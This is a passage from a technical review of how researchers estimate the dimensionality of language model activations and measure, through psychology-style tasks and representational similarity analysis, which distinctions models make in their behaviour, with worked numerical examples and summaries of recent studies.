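Principal component analysis finds the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix. These are perpendicular directions called principal components, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along one of them. The simplest way to count dimensions is to take the fewest components that together account for a chosen share of the variance. If the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1, the first component accounts for 67% of the variance and the first two for 83%, so the count is two at an 80% threshold and three at a 90% threshold.

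The participation ratio needs no threshold:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

For the eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is (4 + 1 + 1)² / (4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2.0. If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is exactly m.

The effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, uses the singular values σᵢ of the table of activations. If that table is mean-centred, its singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, here 2, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives the shares pᵢ, and the effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

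ER = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is 1.04 and the effective rank is 2.83. Some studies compute the entropy from the eigenvalues instead, including *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026). The exponential of that entropy would be 2.38 in this example.

The choice of formula can matter far more than this. The previous section described activations in which one of 768 coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the participation ratio is 1.2 and the effective rank is about 510. The participation ratio is low because one direction accounts for most of the variance, while the effective rank gives much more weight to the 767 small directions. A study that reports the dimensionality of its activations without naming the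 formula is therefore hard to interpret.

Linear counts also depend on the coordinates and the sample. Whitening makes all the eigenvalues equal, so it raises both measures to 768 without adding any information. With n prompts, the activations span at most n − 1 directions after mean-centring, and the participation ratio is too low even when n is well above the number of coordinates d. For independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance, it is about nd/(n + d), so 500 prompts would give roughly 303 when the true value is 768.

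These counts don't account for the readout, unlike the effective rank that *FishBack* computed from the pullback metric. The directions in which the activations vary may not be the ones that affect the output.

### Curves and surfaces

If the activations lie evenly on a circle, at the points (cos θ, sin θ), both eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 1/2, so the participation ratio and the effective rank are both 2. The intrinsic dimension is 1, because the single number θ locates every point. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) uses "embedding dimensionality" for the quantity that is 2 here. The gap between embedding and intrinsic dimensionality has no upper limit. With θ again evenly spread, the curve (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 10θ, sin 10θ) has a participation ratio of 20 and an intrinsic dimension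 of 1.

Nearest-neighbour estimators infer dimension from how quickly the number of nearby points grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions. In a large enough sample of the circle, the closest neighbours all lie along the arc, so doubling the radius doubles their number and the estimate is close to 1.

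The most widely used of these estimators is TwoNN, from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour, the nearest one is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/m of the centre is then m⁻ᵈ, because a ball that is m times smaller has mᵈ times less volume. This is also the chance that the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds m. It follows that ln(r₂/r₁) has an average of 1/d, which gives the estimate

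d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁),

where the sum runs over all N points. A mean log ratio of 0.05 gives a dimension of 20. The second neighbour is then typically only 3.5% farther away than the first, so the estimate depends on very small differences in distance.

TwoNN has several versions, which all agree on ideal data, but outliers affect them differently. Facco and colleagues sorted the ratios, fitted a straight line to −ln(1 − F) against ln(r₂/r₁), and took its slope as the dimension. Here F is the fraction of points with a ratio no larger than the given one. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) defines the estimate as the average of −ln(1 − F)/ln(r₂/r₁) over the points.

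The maximum-likelihood estimator, which Levina and Bickel published in 2004, uses k neighbours. For one point x with neighbours at distances T₁ to Tₖ, the estimate is

d(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ ln(Tₖ/Tᵢ) ]⁻¹,

with the sum running from i = 1 to k − 1. If the three nearest neighbours are at distances 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the two logarithms are 0.223 and 0.105, their average is 0.164, and the estimate is 6.1. Researchers then average over points, often by averaging the reciprocals 1/d(x) and inverting the result. With k = 2 and this kind of average, the estimator is the same as the TwoNN formula above.

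Both methods assume that the density is nearly constant and the surface nearly flat within each neighbourhood, and that the points are independent samples. With 2,500 points, Facco and colleagues obtained 2.01 for a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, which shows that moderate curvature has little effect on the estimate. They obtained 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces they joined to remove the edges. For a 20-dimensional distribution with extreme outliers, the estimate was only 6.05, but it rose to 22.16 when they left the 10% of points with the largest ratios out of the line fit. This correction works only for the line fit, because even ideal data contain some large ratios, and leaving those points out of the average would raise a correct estimate of 20 to about 27.

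### The rise and fall across layers

The estimated dimension of language model activations is far below their number of coordinates. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) ran six models on Wikipedia passages and recorded about 1,800 activations per layer, one at every token position. The table shows the highest estimate for any layer after the embedding, and the maximum-likelihood estimate for the final layer.

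| Model | Coordinates | TwoNN, peak | Maximum likelihood, peak | Maximum likelihood, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The TwoNN peaks correspond to 1 to 3% of the coordinates and vary little with model size. The sample size was also about the same for every model, so a shared bias may account for some of this agreement.

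In all six models the estimate rises to a peak in the middle layers and falls towards the output. Ansuini and colleagues described this kind of profile in image networks in 2019. Valeriani and colleagues (2023) found an early peak, a valley and a less consistent second peak in transformers for images and proteins, and ran a preliminary test on one language model. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five language models, each with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 coordinates. They recorded the activation of the last token in 20-token passages from three collections of text, using 10,000 passages for each estimate.

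The estimates were on the order of ten and peaked roughly between layers 6 and 20, except in OPT-6.7B, where the main peak was between layers 17 and 23. An untrained model had no peak, and in Pythia-6.9B the estimates increased during training. When the researchers shuffled the words of each collection before cutting it into passages, the estimates stayed low in all layers. Probes for syntax and meaning began to perform fairly well at about the same depth as the peak. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model first processes the meaning of the text in the layers where the estimates peak, whereas Valeriani and colleagues had placed that stage in the later layers where the estimates dip. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, report that the estimates rose and then fell across the layers of 28 models answering multiple-choice questions, with a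 clearer peak in the MLP outputs than in the residual stream.

How the estimated dimension changes across layers depends on which activations are used. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) estimated a separate dimension for each of 2,244 documents from the activations of all its 1,024 tokens. They also found a peak in the early to middle layers, but shuffling the tokens raised it, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling lowered it. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of activations, since they compared tokens within a single text and Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of different texts.

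Even the rise and fall does not appear in every study. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, recorded the last activation at every step as a model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The maximum-likelihood estimate of dimension fell in the middle layers, where other studies had found a peak. In the same layers, a probe trained to recognise patterns such as ABBA in one set of words transferred best to a different set. Zhang and colleagues associate abstraction with a low dimension, whereas Cheng and colleagues associate it with a high one. The two studies used different tasks and sets of activations, so a layer's dimension alone is not a reliable sign of abstraction.

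### Sample size and near-duplicates

If the assumptions hold, the random error of TwoNN is about d/√N, which is only 0.5 for an estimate of 20 from 1,800 points. The main error is systematic and arises because nearest neighbours are far away in many dimensions. Suppose that 5,000 points fill a ball evenly. The nearest neighbour of a point at the centre is at about 1.4% of the radius in two dimensions, but 84% in 50 dimensions. The neighbourhood then extends most of the way to the edge, so we can no longer assume that the density within it is constant.

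Schulte and Rügamer tested both estimators on 5,000 points from balls of known dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension increased. Using more neighbours did not remove the error. Adding unused coordinates to 50-dimensional data made little difference, so the error depends on the dimension of the data rather than the width of the layer. However, Facco and colleagues report overestimates for cubes with ordinary edges and for Gaussian clouds, in tests of up to 20 dimensions.

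Duplicates can also have a large effect. Two identical prompts give identical activations, so r₁ is zero and the ratio is undefined. Exact copies are easy to remove, but passages that differ only in a date or a name may remain. If the mean log ratio is 0.05 for 99% of the points, and the other 1% have a near-copy at a thousandth of the distance to their second neighbour, that 1% raises the overall mean to 0.119 and lowers the estimate from 20 to 8.4. Fitting a line without the largest ratios protects against this, as does comparing more distant neighbours.

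*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduced an estimator called Gride. It can use the distances to more distant neighbours, such as the 16th and 32nd, which makes it less sensitive to noise than TwoNN. Varying which neighbours it uses shows how the estimate changes with scale. Cheng and colleagues used Gride to look for a range of scales over which the estimate was roughly constant. Such a plateau is better evidence than an estimate at a single scale, but changing the scale can also change what the estimator measures.

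### Repeated words and neighbourhood scale

In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) give an example in which the scale reverses a conclusion. They cut passages from Wikipedia so that each ended in a noun or a preposition, and recorded the last activation in Qwen3-8B. With 10,000 passages per class, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer. The sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, so this result doesn't establish that nouns have more varied meanings. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each class and 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

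Activations for the same word tend to lie close together, even in different contexts. Suppose that the sample has N passages and n different final words, each with m = N/n passages. A point then has at most m − 1 neighbours with the same word. Gride at scale k compares the distances to neighbours k/2 and k. If k is smaller than m, both neighbours can belong to the same word, and the estimate describes how the activation of that word varies with context. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime. Once k/2 reaches m, both neighbours must belong to other words, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged, which is the global regime. The change begins at k = m, or equivalently at

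n = N/k.

With 10,000 passages and k = 128, the formula gives 78 words. The first comparison had on average about 233 passages per preposition but fewer than four per noun. The prepositions were therefore mostly in the local regime and the nouns in the global one, so the two estimates measured different things.

To test the formula, Osman and colleagues kept the number of passages at 10,000 and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. Fewer nouns gave higher estimates in the local regime, while more nouns raised the estimates in the global regime, up to a ceiling. In all eight models, the change between regimes occurred where the formula predicts, and this also held with the maximum-likelihood estimator. The assumption that activations cluster by word held almost perfectly in the early and middle layers. In the last layers, however, only 20% to 40% of the neighbours expected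 to share a word did so in the most varied samples. Samples close to the change between regimes therefore showed a second peak in the late layers, which Osman and colleagues consider an artefact. The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so repeated words do not explain it.

Ordinary text mixes the local and global regimes because some words are much more frequent than others. If "the" makes up 5% of a text, it ends about 500 of 10,000 randomly cut passages, while many rarer words end only one. At k = 64, the estimate is local for "the" and global for the rare words. This mixing could affect comparisons between languages, subjects or parts of speech, so such studies should report the number of different final tokens along with N and k. It cannot explain why shuffling lowered the estimates of Cheng and colleagues, because shuffling leaves word frequencies unchanged.

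### Whether the dimension really rises

Schulte and Rügamer raise a more fundamental objection to the layer profiles. They prove that the true intrinsic dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next. The proof requires each layer to be Lipschitz, meaning it cannot multiply the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor. Common network components meet this condition, though standard attention does so only when its inputs lie in a bounded region. Such a map can bend or flatten a curve, but it can't turn it into a surface. So estimates that rise in the early layers cannot be tracking the true dimension, even allowing for a constant bias.

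The true dimension of a language model's activations is uninformative because it is zero in every layer. There are only countably many finite prompts, so the possible activations are separate points. An estimate above zero describes how the points are spread at the distances between neighbours in the sample.

Facco and colleagues meant to measure such a scale-dependent quantity from the start. They point out that with unlimited samples, a molecule of N atoms would have a dimension of 3N, although it can move appreciably in far fewer directions. They also simulated a flat sheet with very slight noise in 20 further directions. The estimate was 2 with about 1,000 points, and it rose when more points brought the neighbours close enough for the noise to matter. If a network layer magnified that noise a thousandfold, the estimate for 1,000 points would rise well above 2, even though the true dimension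 was 22 both before and after. The proof thus rules out one interpretation of the profiles but leaves open whether more directions vary noticeably in the middle layers.

Schulte and Rügamer also examined what makes the estimates rise. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, activations became longer and farther apart with depth. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brings their ratio closer to one and raises the estimate. For example, if the first two neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.2, the estimated dimension is 5.5. Adding 2 to both distances raises it to 15.5. Doubling both would leave it unchanged, so longer activations alone do not explain the rise.

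The estimates closely followed the entropy of the eigenvalues, which rose in the early layers and fell again later. Schulte and Rügamer found the same resemblance in several image networks. They suggest, based on the similar shape of the curves across layers, that the profiles mainly show how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. The example of the circle shows that the two measures are not interchangeable, but the similarity is a good reason to report both.

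### Why dimension does not count distinctions

It is tempting to assume that a model with higher-dimensional activations can make more distinctions. Suppose that two activations are distinguishable only if they differ by at least a step s along some coordinate. A region with side L in d dimensions then holds about

(L/s)ᵈ

distinguishable states. A curve of length 10 with a step of 0.5 holds 20 states, while a cube of side 2 with a step of 1 holds 2³ = 8. The curve has one dimension and the cube has three, but the curve has room for more distinctions.

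For a fixed ratio L/s above one, each extra dimension multiplies the number of states by L/s. With L/s = 2, there are about a million states in 20 dimensions and four million in 22. The count is equally sensitive to the ratio. If L/s is 1.5, 20 dimensions hold only about 3,300 states. An estimate of the dimension that is accurate to within one or two is therefore little use for counting states unless we also know the size of the region and the step quite precisely.

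Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the number of states is a product of separate ratios Lᵢ/sᵢ, one for each direction. A direction in which the activations vary by less than one step adds no states. For example, a region measuring 10 by 0.3 by 0.3 has three dimensions, but if the step is 0.5 in every direction, it holds only 20 states in a row. With enough samples, a nearest-neighbour estimator would detect all three dimensions, just as it detected the slight noise around the flat sheet.

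When activations form clusters, their intrinsic dimension can differ even more from the number of distinctions in the model's behaviour. Ten widely spaced points have an intrinsic dimension of zero, but a readout can assign a different answer to each of them. A readout may also give the same answer everywhere in a single cloud that varies in 20 dimensions. In a multiple-choice task with four options, the model can make only four different choices, whatever the dimension of its activations.

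In a related result, Mabrok treats each token as a representative of a region in a k-dimensional space of activations. He proves that the average distortion from using N tokens is at least a constant times (V/N)^(2/k), where V is the volume of the space. Distortion behaves like a squared distance, so the lower limit on the typical distance to a representative shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/k). With k = 20, a vocabulary ten times as large would reduce this limit by only 11%. The limit also depends on V, so the dimension alone does not determine how finely a vocabulary can divide the space.

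The step s is harder to obtain than L or d because it depends on the readout, so the positions of the activations alone do not determine it. It can also differ between directions and between parts of the space, such as the inside and the edge of the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found. To find s, researchers have to measure which differences between activations show up in the model's answers.

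## Measuring the distinctions a model makes in its behaviour

Researchers measure the distinctions a model makes mostly with tasks from psychology. Psychologists cannot record a person's mental representations directly, so they ask many simple questions and infer from the answers which things the person can tell apart and which seem similar to them. The same tasks work on language models, and researchers can often read the model's answer probabilities too.

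### Two-way forced choice

In a two-way forced choice, the model has to pick one of two options, such as the larger of two quantities. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) used this task with 1,500 pairs of quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", whose ratios ranged from 1.05 to 3. Plotting accuracy against the ratio gives a psychometric function, which normally rises from 50% (chance) towards 100%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 75.2% at the smallest ratio to 89.2% at the largest.

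Accuracy is hard to compare between tasks, because guessing gives 50% with two options but 33% with three. The quantity d-prime, or d′, avoids this problem by expressing the difference in units of noise. Suppose that each option evokes an internal value with random scatter of standard deviation 1, and that the average values for the two options are d′ apart. An observer who picks the option with the larger value compares two noisy numbers. Their difference has a standard deviation of √2, so the choice is correct with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With z as the inverse of Φ, this gives

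d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct).

An accuracy of 76% gives a z of 0.706 and a d′ of 1.0. Accuracies of 92% and 99% give d′ values of 2.0 and 3.3. The noisy system in the first section, with averages three units apart and a standard deviation of 3, also has a d′ of 1. An observer there was right only 69% of the time, rather than 76%, because it saw a single response, while a forced choice provides a response to each option.

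A language model has no such noise if researchers always take its most probable answer, as Cacioli did. The proportion correct is then an average over different pairs of quantities, and d′ describes how the answers vary from pair to pair. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different values of d′ simply because one used more varied pairs.

The Weber fraction is the relative difference at which accuracy reaches a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 75%, a model with a Weber fraction of 0.20 tells 100 from 120 in three out of four trials. Under Weber's law the fraction is the same at every magnitude, so the model would do equally well with 1,000 and 1,200. A higher threshold gives a larger fraction. If d′ grows in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio, the same model has a Weber fraction of 0.41 at a threshold of 90%. After correcting for a preference for one answer position,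 Cacioli estimated a Weber fraction of 0.20 for Llama, within the range of 0.10 to 0.25 that he gives for people. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36, so the model could be much better or much worse than people.

### Triplets, word lists and free association

There is no correct answer to how similar a cup is to a glass, and collecting a rating for every pair becomes impractical when there are many items. In the odd-one-out task, a model or person is given three items and picks the one least similar to the other two. Each choice implies that the remaining two items are more similar to each other than either is to the one picked. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) reports 1.45 million choices by online workers for a set of 1,854 objects, which form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. The third item provides the context for comparing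 the other two. Tomato and milk belong together when the third item is a table, but milk and wine may be the closer pair when it is wine. A similarity estimated from many triplets is an average over these contexts, so it also depends on which other objects the researchers included.

In a variant, the model judges which of two items is more similar to a third. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) put 35,000 such questions about 128 objects to each of 77 models. They had estimated that they needed at least about 26,900 answers to place the objects in 30 dimensions. This corresponds to n·d·log₂(n) for n objects in d dimensions, or 128 × 30 × 7.

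An algorithm then turns the choices into a map of the objects. A common one for odd-one-out data is SPoSE, short for sparse positive similarity embedding. It gives each object a vector x without negative entries and adjusts the vectors to predict the choices. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) gives the prediction for objects i, j and k as

P(k is the odd one out) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

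If the three products are 2, 1 and 0, in that order, k is the odd one out with probability 67%, j with 24% and i with 9%. SPoSE also penalises large entries, so that each object has only a few substantial ones. *VICE* (2022) criticises this method because the fitted entries mostly do not follow the distribution that the penalty assumes, which can lead to inconsistent solutions when there is little data.

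*From Associations to Activations* showed each model a noun with 16 candidate nouns and had it choose the two most closely related to the first. Each of the 5,000 nouns had 313 trials, in which every other noun appeared as a candidate exactly once. The paper records how often the model made each choice in a table with one row per noun, and treats two nouns as similar if the model tended to choose the same words for both.

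The same models also did free association, in which they saw only the noun and produced five words. Over 126 repetitions per noun, the roughly 630 responses contained only about 22 different words on average. Many pairs of nouns therefore have few or no responses in common. Free association can identify closely related nouns, but it gives little information about whether "guitar" is closer to "lava" or to "tax". The list task forces a choice even among distant candidates, so it can detect weak similarities, although some of these choices may be nearly arbitrary.

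### Comparing output probabilities

When the probabilities are available, researchers can run two inputs with the same question and compare the output distributions p and q directly. Two common measures are the Hellinger distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

H(p, q) = √(½ Σₜ (√pₜ − √qₜ)²)

KL(p‖q) = Σₜ pₜ ln(pₜ/qₜ)

In the example from the first section, the probability of "yes" was 0.50 for A and 0.88 for C, so the Hellinger distance between them is

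√(½ [(0.707 − 0.939)² + (0.707 − 0.345)²]) = 0.30.

The KL divergence is 0.43 from A to C but 0.33 from C to A. It also has no upper limit, and a single token to which q assigns almost no probability can dominate it. The Hellinger distance is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to compare with a table of distances between activations. For small changes, the KL divergence is about four times the squared Hellinger distance, so the choice between the two measures matters mainly for large changes.

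The result can also depend on which tokens researchers compare. If a model begins its reply with "The answer is", the distribution over the whole vocabulary mostly reflects how it phrases the reply. Researchers can instead add up the probabilities of the different spellings of "yes", do the same for "no", and rescale the two totals to sum to 1. They should also report the combined probability of the two answers before rescaling, because if it was only 2%, the rescaled values reveal little about what the model would write.

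When the answer is a single token, reading the model's probabilities is better than sampling answers because it avoids sampling error. A researcher who samples needs about 800 answers to each prompt for the expected gap between probabilities of 0.50 and 0.55 to be twice its standard error, whereas reading the probabilities takes one run per prompt.

Researchers have to sample answers when a model's provider returns only text, and sampling is usually more practical when an answer has many tokens. Sampling is also better when a model reasons before it answers, because the final answer depends on which reasoning the model happens to generate, and the probabilities after a single chain of reasoning do not capture this variation.

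The sampling temperature, a number by which the program divides the logits before the softmax, also affects the result. At a temperature of 0.01, a probability of 0.51 for "yes" becomes 0.98, so samples for this prompt would look much like samples for one on which the model is almost certain. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it is the natural setting for estimating them from samples.

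### A similarity space built from answers alone

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used the odd-one-out task to study GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, whose activations they could not access. They gave both models the 4.7 million triplets from an enlarged version of the human dataset, presenting the 1,854 objects to GPT-3.5 as written descriptions and to Gemini as photographs. They then fitted a SPoSE embedding to each model's choices.

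Du and colleagues started with embeddings of 100 dimensions, removed weak and redundant ones, and kept the top 66 to match an existing human embedding, so the number 66 is not an independent finding. Predictions had stopped improving at about 60 dimensions. Many of the dimensions were easy to label, for example as related to animals, food or electronics.

To check the embeddings, the researchers used all possible triplets of 48 objects to measure how similar the objects were to each other, then compared the results with the similarities the embeddings predicted. They also predicted individual choices they had not used for fitting. Since a model does not always repeat its choice, they presented 1,000 triplets to each model between 14 and 25 times to estimate a noise ceiling, the best accuracy any prediction could reach.

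| Check | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and measured similarity | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Held-out choices predicted correctly | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Accuracy as a share of the ceiling | 87% | 86% | 95% |
| Share of the range from chance to the ceiling | 74% | 74% | 91% |

The shares of the ceiling that Du and colleagues emphasise include what guessing would achieve, which is 51% of the ceiling for GPT-3.5. The last row subtracts chance and shows that the embeddings miss about a quarter of the predictable part of both models' choices. The low noise ceilings are surprising because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.01, at which a model should nearly always repeat its most probable answer.

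Du and colleagues also fitted each embedding 20 more times from different random starting points. For GPT-3.5, 37 of the 66 dimensions had an average correlation above 0.90 with their best match in the new fits, and the lowest was above 0.51. Gemini's dimensions were less stable, and one averaged only 0.22. To test the overall structure, the researchers assigned each object to whichever of 18 categories had the nearest average. This method classified 83% of objects correctly with the GPT-3.5 embedding and 78% with the Gemini embedding, compared with about 10% by chance.

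These checks show that the models' choices have a consistent structure, but they do not show that the activations share it. SPoSE's constraints make it produce sparse, non-negative dimensions from any set of choices. For two open models, Du and colleagues compared similarity in the choices with cosine similarity between activations. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, although the Qwen2-VL activations came from its image encoder, not from the language model that produced the answers.

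### What spoils the measurement

A model may prefer the first or second option regardless of content. If the correct option appears equally often in each position, a model that always picks the same position scores exactly 50%, which looks like an inability to do the task. Splitting accuracy by the correct option's position reveals the bias, because accuracy is close to 100% for one position and 0% for the other. Cacioli's original prompts had no labels on the options and produced this pattern, so he added the labels A and B and used each model's chat format. Even then, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 50.0% on pairs of ordinary numerals because of position bias. It scored 74.8% on apparently harder questions with phrases such as "three dozen", so it probably had some ability to compare numbers.

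A weaker bias makes d′ too low. Suppose a model answers "A" in 95% of trials when A is correct and in 60% when B is correct. Its accuracy is 67.5%, which gives a d′ of 0.64 with the formula above. The formula (z(0.95) − z(0.60))/√2 corrects for the bias and gives 0.98. Presenting every pair in both orders makes this correction possible. For the triplets, Du and colleagues report no check in their main text of whether the order of the objects affected the choice.

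Tasks that are too easy are also uninformative. Llama answered 99.9% of the numeral pairs correctly, so its psychometric function was flat and gave no threshold. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on the verbal questions was less extreme, but still so high at most of the magnitudes tested that the confidence interval for its Weber fraction of 0.18 extended from 0.04 to 1.53. A flat function at 50% is equally uninformative, because it does not show why the model failed.

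One possible reason is that the model does not follow instructions. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, may respond to a question with another question. The base version of Llama-3-8B scored 50.0% on the verbal questions, compared with 78.5% for the instruction-tuned version. Studdiford and colleagues added "Answer:" to the prompt for base models, which makes an answer a more natural continuation. They still found that instruction-tuned models made choices more like people's than base models did, and interpret this as a difference in how the models represent concepts. Some of the gap could instead come from base models answering less consistently, since the embeddings depend entirely on the answers.

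Instruction-tuned models do not always follow the instructions either. In the word-list task, the share of valid first responses ranged from 62% to 97% across models. After an invalid response, the researchers restated the rules, and if the model failed again, they retried up to five times with random sampling. This raised the share of valid responses above 96% for seven of the eight models and to 87% for the eighth. Discarding the trials that still failed distorts the measured similarities if the failures are concentrated on certain words, but not if they are random.

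The wording of the task can change what the answers measure. The word-list prompt asks for words that are similar or closely related, and gives "cat" and "leash" as example answers for "dog". A cat is similar to a dog, but a leash is only related to one, so a prompt about similarity alone might produce a different map. Du and colleagues mention wording as a possible limitation and expect its effect to be negligible. One could test this by repeating part of the experiment with other wordings. The wording matters if the resulting similarities correlate less across wordings than between two halves of the data with the same wording.

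Finally, a task may test a second skill besides the one it is meant to measure. Cacioli also asked models to compare durations and distances, and both Llama and Mistral scored between 47% and 50%. The items had mixed units, so a model had to convert between them to compare, say, one year with 200 days. Cacioli had planned to use a single unit if equal amounts in different units produced dissimilar activations. They did, but he did not run that version. The scores therefore do not show whether the models failed at the comparison or the conversion.

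### Failing to tell things apart and failing to say so

All of these faults can hide a distinction the model makes. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering "A" rather than "B" are 6 when A is correct and 4 when B is correct. The probability of "A" is 99.8% in the first case and 98.2% in the second. The model almost always answers "A" and scores about 51%, but its log-odds separate the two cases perfectly. A researcher who looked only at the answers would conclude that the model cannot distinguish the cases. Reading the probabilities, or averaging the log-odds over both orders of the options, would reveal the difference.

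Probabilities do not reveal a distinction that the model never uses for the question being asked. The model may still use that distinction elsewhere, for example by continuing a story about a five-minute delay differently from one about a two-hour delay. A score at chance is therefore evidence about one task in one format. It is stronger evidence that the model cannot make the distinction if the model also fails on reworded versions and on other tasks that depend on the distinction, but passes a control task with the same answer format.

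Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a model makes a distinction when it answers correctly using some other difference between the options. For example, if the task is to choose the larger number and all the pairs resemble 9 and 100, the model could choose the number with more digits without comparing magnitudes. Pairs with the same number of digits, such as 47 and 83, rule out this strategy.

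## Comparing activation distances with behavioural similarity

Researchers usually compare activation distances with similarity in the model's answers using representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA correlates two tables of pairwise distances for the same items, one from the activations and one from the answers. The activations and answers don't need the same units or number of dimensions, because RSA compares only the distances.

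### Six pairs of objects

Suppose a researcher records a model's activations for "cup", "bowl", "plate" and "guitar", and has the same model do the odd-one-out task with these and many other objects. For each of the six pairs that the four objects form, the researcher computes the distance between the activations and how often the model picked one of the two as the odd one out when both appeared in a trial. The researcher then ranks the pairs by each measure.

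| Pair | Activation distance | Rank | Share of trials separated | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup, bowl | 2.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| bowl, plate | 2.6 | 2 | 0.26 | 1 |
| cup, plate | 3.4 | 3 | 0.38 | 3 |
| plate, guitar | 7.0 | 4 | 0.90 | 4 |
| cup, guitar | 7.3 | 5 | 0.95 | 6 |
| bowl, guitar | 7.9 | 6 | 0.93 | 5 |

The rankings differ by two swaps of neighbouring ranks, so four pairs are off by one rank each. Spearman's rank correlation for m pairs with rank differences d is

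ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)),

which gives 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. A rank correlation only assumes that larger activation distances go with larger differences in behaviour. Many studies use Pearson's correlation instead, which is highest when the relationship is a straight line. If the activations lie on a curve, the result may also depend on whether the researcher measures distance straight across or along the curve.

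The six pairs aren't independent, because they share items. If the activation for "guitar" moves away from the others, three distances grow together. A test that assumes independence is therefore an unreliable way to judge whether 0.89 could be a coincidence. That test gives a p-value of 12/720, or 0.017, because 12 of the 720 possible orderings of six values match a given ordering at least this well.

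The Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967, deals with this by shuffling items instead of pairs. The researcher keeps one table fixed, reassigns the four names in the other, and computes the correlation again. Four names have only 24 possible arrangements. The original arrangement gives the highest correlation here, so the p-value is 1/24, or 0.042, which is the lowest possible with four items. With thousands of items there are too many arrangements to try, so researchers draw a random sample. With 999 random arrangements, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001.

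The relabellings also show that most of the correlation comes from the guitar being unlike the tableware. In the six of the 24 arrangements where "guitar" keeps its own name, the correlation is at least 0.66, and it never exceeds 0.20 in the other 18. Among the three dishes alone, the correlation is only 0.5. A high RSA correlation over many kinds of objects can likewise come from differences between a few broad categories, even if we can learn little from the activations about which members of a category the model treats as similar.

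Noise in the behavioural table also limits the correlation. If repeating the experiment gives a table that correlates at 0.64 with the first, even activation distances that matched the model's true tendencies perfectly would correlate at only √0.64 = 0.80 with either table.

### Neighbours, dot products and new items

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the fraction of an item's k nearest neighbours in one table that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other. The overlap expected by chance is about k divided by the number of other items, so with 5,000 words it would be 0.001 for k = 5 and 0.04 for k = 200. The measure can detect agreement about close neighbours that RSA misses among millions of unrelated pairs. However, it doesn't measure how the neighbourhoods are arranged, so two tables could have identical neighbours but differ on whether tools are closer to animals or to furniture.

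Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of dot products. If Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the mean-centred activations for items i and j, and Lᵢⱼ is the corresponding value in a second set, then
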